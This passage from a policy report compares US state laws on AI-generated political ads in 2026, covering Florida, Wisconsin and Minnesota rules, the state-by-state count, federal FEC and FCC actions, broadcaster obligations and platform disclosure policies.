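In Minnesota, a convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or the office, a much greater deterrent than the fine. Sponsors had spent about $550,000 on the average unlabelled ad by September, so Wisconsin's $1,000 penalty would add less than 0.2 percent to the cost. The total would be higher if each airing counted as a separate violation, which the statute neither specifies nor rules out.

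Individuals as well as committees can be liable. The Florida staff analysis cites older cases in which an officer of a political committee was personally liable for a missing sponsor disclaimer and the president of a consulting firm paid penalties along with the firm. In California, anyone can sue to have a deepfake taken down, while in Maryland only the state can enforce the law.

### Four ads under three statutes

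Suppose a candidate for a state legislature runs four television ads in late October, after absentee voting has begun. Her campaign committee pays for all of them, and each ends by asking viewers to vote for her. None has an AI disclaimer. The ads meet all three states' tests for timing, sponsor and medium, so whether each one needs a disclaimer depends only on its content and the intent behind it.

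- The crowd ad combines real footage of the candidate speaking with a three-second AI shot of cheering people, none of whom exist.
- The cartoon ad shows an AI-animated caricature of her opponent stuffing cash into a suitcase, while a human narrator criticizes his budget votes.
- The posts ad has an AI copy of the opponent's voice reading his real social media posts, word for word, over a photograph of him.
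- The confession ad is a lifelike AI video of the opponent admitting that he took a bribe, which he never did.

| Ad | Florida | Wisconsin | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI crowd scene | No notice needed | Notice needed | Lawful without a notice |
| Cartoon opponent | Notice probably needed | Notice needed | Lawful without a notice |
| AI voice reading real posts | Notice probably needed | Notice needed | Unsettled |
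| Fabricated confession | Notice needed | Notice needed | Banned |

Wisconsin requires a disclaimer on every ad in the table because AI produced a substantial part of each ad's sound or pictures, and the requirement doesn't depend on anything else about the content. The crowd ad needs its notice for only three seconds. If AI also generated the cheering, the notice's wording changes from "This video content" to "This content."

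Florida's law doesn't cover the crowd ad because the ad combines real footage of the candidate with generated people who don't exist. Even if addressing a crowd that never came counts as an action that did not occur, the ad would not meet the law's intent test, because she made it to help herself. Minnesota's ban doesn't apply either, since the only real person in the ad consented to it.

The cartoon is harder to decide under Florida law. The caricature shows a real person stuffing a suitcase, which he never did, and the sponsor wants to hurt him. The campaign could argue that a drawing doesn't "appear" to show a real person doing anything, but that reading adds a realism test that isn't explicit in the statute. Minnesota's law does have an explicit realism test, and no reasonable viewer would mistake the cartoon for footage.

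In the posts ad, the opponent wrote every word but never read any of it aloud. Florida's requirement covers the ad if reading aloud counts as the "action" that did not occur, and the ad's hostile purpose supplies the intent. Minnesota's definition fits less neatly because of the word "speech."

The confession meets every test for requiring a disclaimer in Florida. It would comply with the state's AI law if the prescribed sentence stayed on screen throughout and the video included a spoken notice, even though the opponent confessed to nothing. The same is true in Wisconsin. The video would also fall under Minnesota's law, because it is realistic, the opponent did not consent, the campaign knows that it is fake, and absentee voting is under way. Adding the words "AI-generated" might not make it legal there. The Eighth Circuit relied on a parody label, from which viewers can learn that the statements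 aren't factual, but a viewer who learns only that AI made the confession could take it for a re-creation of a real one.

If a supporter with no tie to the campaign instead posted the confession for free, Wisconsin's rule would not apply and Florida's probably would not, but Minnesota's still would. If the campaign ran it only outside Minnesota's two windows, Florida and Wisconsin would require a notice and Minnesota would not ban it.

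None of the four ads has an AI disclaimer. All four would break the law in Wisconsin, up to three would in Florida, and one or two would in Minnesota.

### Cases the wording leaves open

Wisconsin's phrase "substantially produced in whole or in part" is ambiguous, because "substantially" suggests a minimum amount of AI and "in part" suggests that a little is enough. It is unclear, for example, whether the phrase covers Bobby Rush's endorsement, in which AI strengthened his real but weakened voice. He spoke the words, but the software changed how he sounded. A campaign that uses AI to remove wind noise from a recording has a stronger case that AI produced none of it. The statute allows the ethics commission to write rules with limited exceptions, which could settle such cases.

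Ads that alter only a candidate's surroundings raise a different problem. A campaign might use AI to empty the seats in real footage of its opponent's rally. Florida's test seems not to apply, because the opponent did give the speech and the generated content shows only empty seats. Yet the ad is false about the crowd, which voters might care about. A Minnesota prosecutor could argue that the opponent never engaged in the "conduct" of speaking to an empty hall, but the defense could reply that the conduct was the speech, which the opponent did give.

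Ads that use a synthetic voice to recite a person's real words may be the most important open case, since the NRSC's video of James Talarico reciting his own posts was of this kind. Minnesota's definition requires that the person "did not in fact engage in such speech." An opponent who wrote the posts did engage in it if "speech" means the message, but not if it means the act of speaking. Courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, which would help the campaign that ran the ad. Its position would weaken if it stitched together posts from different years, because the opponent would never have made the combined statement in any form.

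A Florida campaign can easily remove the doubt by adding the notice. Minnesota's law doesn't prescribe one, but the Eighth Circuit's reasoning suggests that a specific notice could help. For example, an ad could prominently state, "AI voice reading his real posts; he did not record this." If a reasonable person would then no longer believe that the opponent spoke the words, the ad would not be a deep fake.

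## Which states had a rule on election day

On November 3, 2026, 30 states had a law in force on AI content in political ads, and 20 did not. In 27 of the 30, a sponsor could comply by adding an AI disclaimer. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even if they were labeled.

The table below combines two trackers. The list from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does policy research for state lawmakers, had 25 states when Kuckuk presented it in Utah in June 2025. Public Citizen's tracker, updated on October 21, 2026, includes later laws in Rhode Island, Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana. The total of 31 matches NCSL's own count for June 2026. Removing Hawaii, whose law a court struck down, leaves 30.

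| Position on November 3 | Enacted | States (election window in brackets where known) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer law | 2023 | Washington |
| Disclaimer law | 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, California, Colorado (60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election), Delaware, Florida (no window for express advocacy; 30 or 60 days for some other ads), Idaho, Indiana, New Hampshire, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin (no window) |
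| Disclaimer law | 2025 | Kentucky, Montana (60 days, for certain elections), Nevada, North Dakota, Rhode Island |
| Disclaimer law | 2026 | Louisiana, Maine, Tennessee, Vermont |
| Both | 2023 | Michigan |
| Both | 2024 | Mississippi (90 days), New Mexico |
| Both | 2025 | South Dakota |
| Prohibition law | 2019 | Texas (30 days) |
| Prohibition law | 2023 | Minnesota (90 days before a nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts) |
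| Prohibition law | 2026 | Maryland (all year) |
| None in force | | Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Iowa, Kansas, Massachusetts, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia, Wyoming |

"Both" means the state bans some deepfakes but lets a sponsor run them with a label, or has separate prohibition and disclosure laws. South Dakota's statute, for example, is titled "An Act to Prohibit the Use of a Deepfake to Influence an Election," yet NCSL lists it under disclosure. For a sponsor, these laws work much like disclaimer laws. A close reading of all 30 statutes would probably move a few more states into this group.

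Oregon was one of two states that were hard to place. It is in the disclaimer group here because a survey for the Wyoming Legislature (2024) describes its law as a disclosure requirement, and OPB describes the Lockwood investigation in the same terms. MultiState, however, lists Oregon among the states that ban deepfakes even with a disclaimer.

NCSL treats California's law as struck down, but the court rulings concerned two statutes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. WashU Law's *Political Media*, a list of state statutes, includes a third, AB 2355, and mentions no ruling against it. Since January 2025, AB 2355 has required political committees to include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." California enacted another election deepfake bill, AB 502, in September 2026, but it probably did not apply to this election because most new California laws take effect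 the following January.

The rules also covered the most ads on election day. Most of the time-limited laws apply during the 90 days before an election, a window that opened on August 5 for this one. In June, FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) called the situation "a free-for-all" because many restrictions had not yet begun to apply.

### Why published counts differ

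News reports in 2026 put the number of states with a rule at 28 to 31, partly because more states enacted laws during the year. Reuters, citing Public Citizen, reported 28 on March 28. Maine, Tennessee and Vermont enacted laws in March, Maryland in May and Louisiana in June.

Counts also differ because some laws were blocked. Curi and Deehan (2026) report in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* that, as of June 23, NCSL counted 29 laws in effect and two struck down, in California and Hawaii. Counting every law passed would give 31. FiftyPlusOne's "at least 29," which it credits to NCSL, is probably the number in effect.

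The trackers also disagree about which laws to count. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, a press release from May, called Maryland the 30th state. The tracker's entries total 30 at that point only if Hawaii is excluded and Pennsylvania is included because of a 2025 law that NCSL doesn't list. Louisiana then brought Public Citizen's count to 31, the same total as NCSL's but for a different set of states. The law firm Wiley's count of "more than 30," in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, covers the widest range of laws. It includes likeness laws such as Virginia's, which neither tracker counts as an election deepfake law.

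Some counts mix bans with disclaimer rules. In an October report on the WMP release, Greenwood said 30 states required some form of disclaimer. Thirty is a reasonable count of the laws in force, but three of them were bans, which a disclaimer does not satisfy. In *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, Solender (2026) counted four states with bans and 27 with disclosure rules, while NCSL counted three and 28 in June. The fourth ban may be Oregon's law, which MultiState classifies as a ban.

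The choice affects how to read the 27 percent figure. WMP found AI ads in 34 states. If only 27 states had a disclaimer requirement in force, at least seven of those 34 had none, rather than the four expected based on Greenwood's number.

### Expensive races in states without a rule

Many of the most expensive Senate races were in states with no rule. In its October releases, WMP singled out nine states for the size of their Senate ad spending or for sharp changes in it: Ohio, Texas, Michigan, Iowa, Georgia, North Carolina, Kansas, Nebraska and South Carolina. Only Texas and Michigan had a law on AI ads. All of the other seven except North Carolina were also electing a governor.

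Iowa's Senate race drew $42 million in ad spending in the two weeks to October 11, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Iowa and Ohio, where $100 million was spent, together accounted for nearly a third of all Senate ad spending in that period. Spending then rose further in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and South Carolina and fell in Georgia and North Carolina, according to the project's *2026 Elections* page. These sums cover all Senate ads, most of which probably had no AI in them, but they show how much advertising ran in states where a sponsor could use AI without having to disclose it under a state AI law.

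In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), mocked Senator Jon Ossoff's reported spending on hair and makeup with a series of deepfakes of him getting beauty treatments. The ads had no AI disclaimer, and Solender notes that Georgia law did not require one. In Michigan, another super PAC's AI ad carried both a written and a spoken disclaimer. This difference is what one would expect if state law affected disclosure, but two examples cannot prove that it did.

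*No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports 10 AI ads in Kansas and three in Missouri through October 11, based on WMP data obtained for Axios. Sponsors spent around $7 million on the Kansas ads and $1.5 million on Missouri's. Together, the two states accounted for about 6 percent of both the ads and the spending on WMP's national list. The Senate Leadership Fund ran one of the Kansas ads in the race between Senator Roger Marshall and the Democrat Adam Hamilton. Others were in the attorney general's race.

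Officials in both states had little to enforce. The Kansas Public Disclosure Commission can check an ad's "paid for by" line, but its director told Higginbotham that "we do not regulate the truthfulness of political ads." The Missouri Ethics Commission confirmed that the state had no law on AI in campaign ads.

In states without an election rule, other laws still apply to political ads. A candidate can sue for defamation, and since April 2025 New Jersey has had criminal penalties for making or spreading some deepfakes, whatever their subject. But these laws do not require a sponsor to tell viewers that an ad uses an AI-generated crowd or narrator.

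### Laws enacted in 2025 and 2026

Eleven of the 30 states adopted their rules after the 2024 election. All six of the 2025 laws were in force by January 1, 2026, in time for the primaries.

| State | Enacted | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | March 2025 | July 1, 2025 |
| Kentucky | March 2025 | December 1, 2025 |
| North Dakota | April 2025 | August 1, 2025 |
| Montana | May 2025 | October 1, 2025 |
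| Nevada | June 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Rhode Island | July 2025 | July 2, 2025 |
| Vermont | March 2026 | March 5, 2026 |
| Maine | March 2026 | By June 23, per NCSL |
| Tennessee | March 2026 | By June 23, per NCSL |
| Maryland | May 2026 | June 1, 2026 |
| Louisiana | June 2026 | By June 23, per NCSL |

Political ads were a small part of state legislators' work on deepfakes. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states had adopted in 2025 by July 10, eight concerned political communications and 42 concerned sexually explicit material, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025).

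Louisiana and Maryland took opposite approaches within weeks of each other. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, compares them in *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), which the Kansas Press Association republished. Louisiana requires a clear warning on print, broadcast and online ads that urge a vote for or against a candidate and use AI to show a candidate doing or saying something they didn't. If the violation damaged a candidate's reputation or deceived voters, leaving out the warning can bring a fine of up to $2,000, two years in prison or both. But the law excludes candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of a candidate for Congress needed no warning. Louisiana's governor had vetoed two earlier deepfake bills in June 2024.

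A separate Louisiana law from May 2026 covers campaign calls. Callers who use AI to copy a public figure's voice must disclose this at the start. The state can fine a first-time violator up to $2,500 and a repeat violator up to $5,000.

Maryland's law bans knowingly or recklessly using a realistic deepfake to produce materially false information with an aim such as influencing how people vote. Penalties run up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Prosecutors must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law does not define harm, and Langehennig points out that misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically count. A prosecutor would still have to show such harm even if the deepfake were a fabricated confession to bribery meant to influence votes.

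### Bills that failed

Public Citizen's tracker records where each bill stopped but not why, and the news reports give few reasons. Several bills came close to becoming law. Both chambers in Georgia passed a bill in March 2025, but it died in January 2026. Alaska's legislature passed an election bill only after removing its deepfake provision. Virginia's legislature passed two bills in 2025, but the governor vetoed both. A third Virginia bill passed both chambers in 2026 but failed that March.

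Other bills passed one chamber and stalled in the second. Iowa's House passed one in March 2026, and it failed in April. Missouri's Senate passed one in May 2026, the last month of the session, which left the House little time. The Massachusetts House approved two bills that the Senate never took up. Bills in Arkansas, Nebraska, North Carolina, Oklahoma, South Carolina and West Virginia did not pass either chamber in 2025 or 2026. Ohio's and New Jersey's were still pending in late October. Illinois legislators included several proposals in a broad election bill in May, but the tracker does not show it as enacted.

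A 2024 Kansas bill to outlaw undisclosed AI depictions of candidates stalled in the House, though open opposition does not seem to be the reason. The secretary of state's office had testified for the bill, and it told Higginbotham it would support a similar one. In Missouri, state Senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, filed disclaimer bills in 2025 and 2026, but none passed. Both want legislators to try again in January.

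### One ad in seven states

Suppose a political committee wants to attack one party's candidates for governor in seven states. It makes one 30-second ad in which a realistic AI imitation of the candidate promises to double property taxes, then changes the face and voice for each state. Each version ends by telling viewers to vote against the candidate. The committee plans to run the ads from September 10 through election day.

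- In Ohio and Georgia, it needs no AI disclaimer.
- In Florida, the state's prescribed sentence has to stay on screen from start to finish.
- In Wisconsin, a different sentence has to appear, but only while AI content is playing.
- In Colorado, the ad needs a notice on screen and metadata that identifies the AI tool and gives the date and time the deepfake was made.
- In Texas, the ad can run without a label until October 3. From October 4 it is illegal with or without one.
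- In Maryland, the committee risks prosecution for the whole period, even if it labels the ad.

The committee could make one version of the ad that keeps the Florida and Wisconsin disclaimers on screen throughout and includes Colorado's details in the file. It could run that version in all three states, and also in Ohio and Georgia, where voters would see a disclaimer their states don't require. A sponsor who thinks a label weakens an attack would rather make an unlabeled version for Ohio and Georgia, and AI makes extra versions cheap to produce. No disclaimer would satisfy the law in Maryland, or in Texas after October 3. The committee would have to drop the AI double there and could, for instance, print the candidate's real record on screen instead.

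Television signals also cross state lines. Minneapolis stations reach part of western Wisconsin, so a labelled deepfake about a Wisconsin race could comply with Wisconsin law and still air in Minnesota, which bans deepfakes. It is unclear whether Minnesota could prosecute under its ban when the ad concerns another state's election.

Companies that carry ads also have to track which states hold them responsible for unlabelled ones. The Broadcast Law Blog, which covers legal issues for stations, noted in March 2026 that a few states have inconsistent disclosure requirements in their criminal and civil statutes, so a sponsor can struggle to comply even within one state.

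### The argument over a common standard

Advertisers complain most about the cost and uncertainty of complying with these rules. In *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), a commentary in the trade publication Campaigns & Elections, Divya Sridhar argues that compliance "is not a single checklist," because the requirements vary by state, medium, sponsor, technique and date. A notice designed for television may not fit a six-second video or a small mobile ad. The lawyer Matthew Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, sees no consensus emerging among the states and says campaigns must deal with outdated rules written for other problems.

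Sridhar proposes a voluntary baseline alongside state law. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, has principles for political ads that call for sponsor identification, accessible notice, disclosure and lasting records. A purple icon on an ad can link to verified information about its sponsor. An industry program monitors compliance and can refer cases to government agencies. A voluntary baseline could make good practice easier for companies that already want to follow it, but it would do little about sponsors who prefer not to label their ads. Viewers also have to click the icon to see the sponsor information.

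A federal law could bind that sponsor. Hamilton's campaign in Kansas supports one, and Curi and Deehan reported in August that House Democrats planned to push election deepfake legislation in 2027 if they won back the chamber. The case for a federal law is that voters in Ohio have as much interest as voters in Florida in knowing that a candidate's confession is fake.

Part of the case for leaving the rules to the states is that they had acted, usually with support from both parties, while Congress had passed nothing on the subject. A 2025 House budget proposal would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, which Public Citizen said would undo their work on deepfakes without replacing it with any federal protection. State laws also let legislators try different designs. If a court strikes down one state's law, the others usually remain in force, whereas a flawed national law could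 fail everywhere.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a common standard could either set a minimum or replace state rules. A federal minimum would extend disclaimers to voters in the 20 states without a rule and leave stricter state laws in place, but the committee in the example would still need to check the laws in Texas and Maryland. A federal law that replaced state rules, which lawyers call preemption, would spare the committee that work but would end the bans in Maryland, Minnesota and Texas. Public Citizen objects to preemption, particularly preemption with nothing in return, but not to a federal rule itself.

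States could remove much of the burden by agreeing on one sentence for the notice, one minimum size and one metadata format, even if they still disagreed about which ads need it. If Florida kept exempting AI-generated crowds and Wisconsin kept covering them, a sponsor unsure which rule applied could use the same label in both states.

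## Federal races, broadcasters and online platforms

An ad for the US House or Senate may not need an AI disclaimer, even in a state with a strict AI law. Some legislatures, including Louisiana's, left federal candidates out of their laws. In other states, federal campaign finance law may override the state rule in federal races, though no court appears to have decided this. Congress and the federal agencies have not required a disclaimer themselves. For many Senate ads in 2026, the decision to include one was therefore up to the sponsor and sometimes the company that carried the ad.

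### Whether a state rule applies to a Senate ad

An ad in a federal race needs a state AI disclaimer only if the state's law covers federal candidates. In *AI in Political Advertising*, a client alert from mid-2024, Petro and Bartlett found that some state laws included federal ads and others excluded them. A Massachusetts bill, for example, relied on a state definition of "candidate" that leaves out anyone running for Congress. A 2025 post on the Broadcast Law Blog describes most of the state laws as aimed at state and local elections.

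If the law does cover federal candidates, the Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA), the main federal campaign finance statute, may still preempt it. Under FECA's preemption clause, the act and the FEC's rules "supersede and preempt any provision of State law" with respect to election to federal office.

A Senate campaign that wanted to avoid a state AI rule would first point to the breadth of that wording. FECA and the FEC's rules already govern disclaimers in federal races, including the height of the letters, and a state AI rule would make the same sponsor add another line to the same ad. The campaign could also cite a 2012 advisory opinion about a New Hampshire law that required disclosures in certain telephone polls. The FEC concluded that FECA displaced the law for polls that concerned only federal candidates.

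A state would reply that FECA regulates money. Under the FEC's preemption regulation, federal law displaces state rules on how federal committees organize and register, what they report, and how much they can raise and spend, but states keep their laws on voting fraud and similar offenses. An AI notice discloses how an ad was made, which is not one of the displaced subjects, and a state could argue that a deceptive deepfake is an offense similar to voting fraud.

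Federal appeals courts have reached different results on whether FECA displaces other kinds of state law. In 1993 the Eighth Circuit held that it displaced a Minnesota law that offered public money to congressional candidates who accepted spending limits. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit let a court-appointed receiver use Texas law to recover donations to national party committees from Allen Stanford, a financier who had run a Ponzi scheme. Neither case involved the content of an ad, so the 2012 opinion is probably the closest precedent, though it doesn't bind courts. If a court followed it, the laws most at risk would be those that put an AI disclaimer in the campaign finance code, like Florida's and Wisconsin's. Minnesota's ban applies to anyone who distributes a deepfake and looks more like an anti-fraud law.

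A campaign could normally ask the FEC for a new advisory opinion, but the agency could not issue one while it lacked a quorum. Petro and Bartlett call it "uncertain" whether states can enforce their AI laws against super PACs and other outside sponsors of federal ads.

Oregon officials have acted as if their law applies to federal races. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reports on their investigation of Jonathan Lockwood, a former congressional candidate. Lockwood argues that the state is censoring him (OPB, 2026). He could also argue that FECA displaces the statute. If he were right, unlabelled House and Senate ads would not violate any state's disclaimer law, and the only violations on WMP's list would be in state and local races.

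### The FEC's 2024 decision

In July 2023 Public Citizen asked the FEC to amend its regulation to make clear that FECA's existing ban on impersonation covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. FECA bars federal candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also bars anyone from fraudulently claiming to act for a candidate or party to raise money.

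More than 2,000 public comments followed. The Institute for Free Speech's *REG 2023-02* (2024) urged the FEC to deny the petition, arguing that the proposed rule went too far. On September 19, 2024, the commissioners voted not to open a rulemaking, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), and adopted an interpretive rule instead. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) describes the interpretive rule as guidance that does not bind campaigns. The rule clarifies that the existing ban applies "irrespective of the technology used."

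The vote was 5 to 1, with Vice Chair Ellen Weintraub opposed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024). Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard, who welcomed the guidance, called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, was harsher about the draft, accusing the FEC of preparing to "punt on a simple request" in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*.

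The guidance does little about a typical AI attack ad. Suppose a Senate candidate runs a fabricated video of her opponent confessing to taking a bribe, with a correct "paid for by" line. Public Citizen would say that she is pretending to speak for him by faking his words. She would reply that the sponsor disclaimer tells viewers the message is hers. If a super PAC paid for the same ad, the ban on damaging impersonation would not apply, because it covers only candidates and their agents. The ban on fraudulent fundraising would apply only if the ad asked for money. The guidance does not require an AI disclaimer in any of these cases.

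### The FCC's proposal

The FCC came closer to requiring a disclaimer. In May 2024 its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, circulated a proposal for on-air and written disclosure of AI content in political ads, whether a candidate or an outside group paid for them. The agency published the proposal in late July. Under it, television and radio stations would have used a standardized announcement, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

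Most of the opposition that Petro and Bartlett describe concerned the FCC's authority. Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, told Rosenworcel in a public letter that only the FEC could regulate disclaimers on political communications under federal law. Four Republican senators also questioned the FCC's power to act. Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner, also objected on practical grounds that stations would have to announce AI content while streaming services, which the FCC largely does not regulate, could show the same ad without disclosing it.

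Carr became FCC chairman in January 2025. By March 2026, neither the FCC's effort nor the FEC's had led to national rules, as the Broadcast Law Blog noted. The FCC has been more active on telephone calls, where it has clearer authority. It proposed a $6 million fine for the consultant Steve Kramer and a $2 million fine for the carrier Lingo Telecom over calls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Those cases rested on caller ID and robocall laws, which don't apply to television ads.

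### Bills in Congress

The REAL Political Advertisements Act, first introduced in Congress in 2023, would require a disclaimer on political ads with AI-generated images or video. Kuckuk (2025), in *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of AI*, lists two other bills from the same Congress. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would also have required a disclaimer, and the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned materially deceptive AI media of federal candidates. State laws are similarly split between labelling deepfakes and banning them.

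The second pair had support from both parties, and the Senate's rules committee advanced both bills in 2024. According to the law firm Brooks Pierce, then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer wanted to pass legislation before that November's election, while Minority Leader Mitch McConnell reportedly feared that broad bills would censor political speech. All three bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and no version of them had become law by the 2026 election. The AI Ads Act of July 2026 is narrower: it would extend the impersonation ban but would not require a general AI notice.

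### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

While these bills stalled, other federal proposals would have removed the state rules for all races, not just federal ones. The House's 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation with no exemption for election laws, but the Senate removed the ban that July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and government purchasing, but it did not name election laws among the exceptions.

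An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the disclaimer laws stayed in force. In May 2026 the administration and some congressional Republicans were still pressing for preemption, according to Public Citizen. Supporters argue that differing state AI rules slow innovation, as reported in Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*.

How much state law a federal override would remove depends on its exceptions. An undated Senate Commerce Committee memo describes a preemption provision that would let states keep criminal penalties for distributing AI deepfakes but end the right of victims of sexually explicit deepfakes to sue under state law. The passage is about sexual images, so it applies to elections only by analogy. If Congress treated election deepfakes the same way, Minnesota's and Texas's criminal bans would survive, but candidates'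 lawsuits and Wisconsin's civil penalty probably would not. Florida might keep its misdemeanor for a missing notice but lose its fines. An override meant to relieve advertisers could therefore leave the harshest state laws in force.

### What a station can do with an unlabelled ad

Broadcasters have less freedom than most companies to turn down an ad. Section 315 of the Communications Act forbids stations and local cable systems to censor a "use," which in practice means an ad that features a legally qualified candidate and is bought by the candidate or the candidate's committee. An ad for a federal candidate usually qualifies because it has to include the candidate's spoken approval. A station can't avoid this rule by refusing to sell time for Senate races, because another part of the act entitles federal candidates to reasonable access to the airwaves.

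If a Senate candidate submits an unlabelled deepfake of her opponent, the station can ask her to add a notice but has to run the ad if she refuses. Putting its own notice over her images would risk breaking the federal rule against censoring candidates' ads. The station is not liable for what the ad contains. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that a station cannot be sued for defamation over a candidate's broadcast that it had no power to edit.

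Ads from super PACs and other outside groups have no such protection. A station can reject them, or accept them only with an AI disclaimer. Because it has that choice, it can be liable for defamation, particularly if it keeps running an ad after someone has shown that the ad is false. Even if the station wins the case, it has to pay for its defense. The Broadcast Law Blog gives two examples from before generative AI. Trump sued a station in Rhinelander, Wisconsin, over an ad that spliced his words to suggest he had called COVID a hoax, and the case was eventually dismissed. Evan McMullin, a Senate candidate in Utah, sued stations over an ad edited to make it sound as if he had called all Republicans racist, when he had said only that some were.

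| Who carries the unlabelled ad | A federal candidate's own ad | An outside group's ad |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast station or local cable system | Cannot refuse or edit it over its content; not liable for the content | Can refuse it or insist on a label; may be liable for defamation |
| Streaming service | Can refuse it or insist on a label; may be liable for defamation | Can refuse it or insist on a label; may be liable for defamation |

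State AI laws mostly follow this division, with variations. Idaho exempts stations only for ads that Section 315 requires them to carry. In Indiana, a company that distributes an ad is liable only if it removes the required notice. New York makes some or all of its exemptions depend on whether the company has told every advertiser that AI ads must comply with state law. A station that never did so could lose its exemption for an ad it had no reason to suspect.

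Section 315 provides a second preemption argument. Petro and Bartlett expected challengers to use it against state AI rules for candidates' ads, because a state can't order a station to block ads that federal law requires it to air. They thought a disclaimer rule for outside groups' ads might survive. The argument is strongest for stations, because a state that fined only the campaign would not be requiring the station to censor anything.

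### Disclosure rules on Google and Meta

Some online platforms have stricter rules than many states. Google announced in 2023 that it would require a prominent notice on political ads that used AI to alter images or sounds, according to Fortune's *Political Ads* archive. The original policy covered realistic but inauthentic depictions of people or events and exempted minor edits such as cropping and color correction.

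Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed in January 2024. Its policy required political advertisers to disclose realistic images, video or audio that showed a real person doing or saying something they hadn't, a realistic person who doesn't exist, or a realistic event that never happened. The generated handshake that needs no notice in Florida would need one on Facebook under this policy. Both companies still had disclosure rules for political ads in June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. TikTok has banned political ads since 2019.

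These rules apply in Kansas and Georgia as well as in Florida, and to Senate races as well as state ones. An unlabeled ad can therefore be lawful and still violate a platform's terms, in which case the platform usually rejects the ad or restricts the account. States have had trouble making platforms do more. According to Holtzman Vogel's *Don't California My Arizona*, a federal judge struck down a California law on the subject, and the ruling is now on appeal.

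Platforms depend heavily on advertisers to declare AI use, and some cases are unclear. Adam Hamilton's Senate campaign told Higginbotham that it had used an AI voice-over in one Meta ad, but a synthetic narrator who imitates nobody may fall outside a rule about realistic people and events. When an advertiser declares AI use, Meta attaches the information to the ad and to its public ad library. Researchers who watched only the video would probably count such an ad as unlabelled, even though people on Facebook had access to a notice.

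There is little evidence on how often advertisers comply. In the closest test, in 2024, the watchdog group Global Witness submitted eight ads containing election misinformation to several platforms and withdrew them before they could run. Fortune (2024) reports that TikTok approved four despite its ban on political ads, Facebook approved one, and YouTube did best. The test measured whether reviewers could spot false claims about elections. Undeclared AI may be harder to spot because a well-made video may not contain any claim that a reviewer can check.

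Other evidence shows only the reach of such ads. A nonprofit's AI ads mocking James Talarico had drawn about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22, according to Tuquero, and most of the ads were still on X.

### An Ossoff ad on three kinds of screen

On September 4, 2026, the Senate Leadership Fund released one of its unlabelled AI ads about Senator Jon Ossoff's hair and makeup. Buis (2026), in *Ossoff Holds Virtual Conference as New Makeup Ad Drops*, quotes its advice that he "put down the mascara and join the real world." Georgia had no rule against the ad, and the FEC's guidance didn't apply because the sponsor was a super PAC and the ad did not pretend to come from Ossoff.

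If the fund took the ad to an Atlanta television station, the station could accept it, turn it down or ask for a label. According to Solender, Ossoff told C-SPAN that "the ad should come down immediately," but the station's lawyers would want to know which factual claim was false. The press had reported his spending on hair and makeup. The beauty treatments on screen were invented, but to win a defamation suit he would have to show that viewers took them as real, that they hurt his reputation, and that the station knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The lawyers would probably consider the ad safe to run. If his opponent, Representative Mike Collins, had bought time for the same 30-second ad for his own campaign, the station would have had to run it.

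A streaming service could refuse the ad from either sponsor. It could also show the ad without a notice, and the FCC's abandoned proposal would not have changed that.

The fund posted its ads to YouTube and X. A paid placement on YouTube or Facebook would call for a declaration under the platform's policy, since the ad realistically showed Ossoff doing something he had not done. A free post is not a political ad, so other rules apply, such as YouTube's labels for altered video. Either way, the platform's label would not be part of the video. In November 2025, Collins's campaign posted a video on X that used AI to make Ossoff appear to say things he had not said. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) noticed a small disclaimer in the video itself. Georgia did not require the disclaimer, but it would have remained in any uncut repost.

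## Unlabelled ads tested against the law

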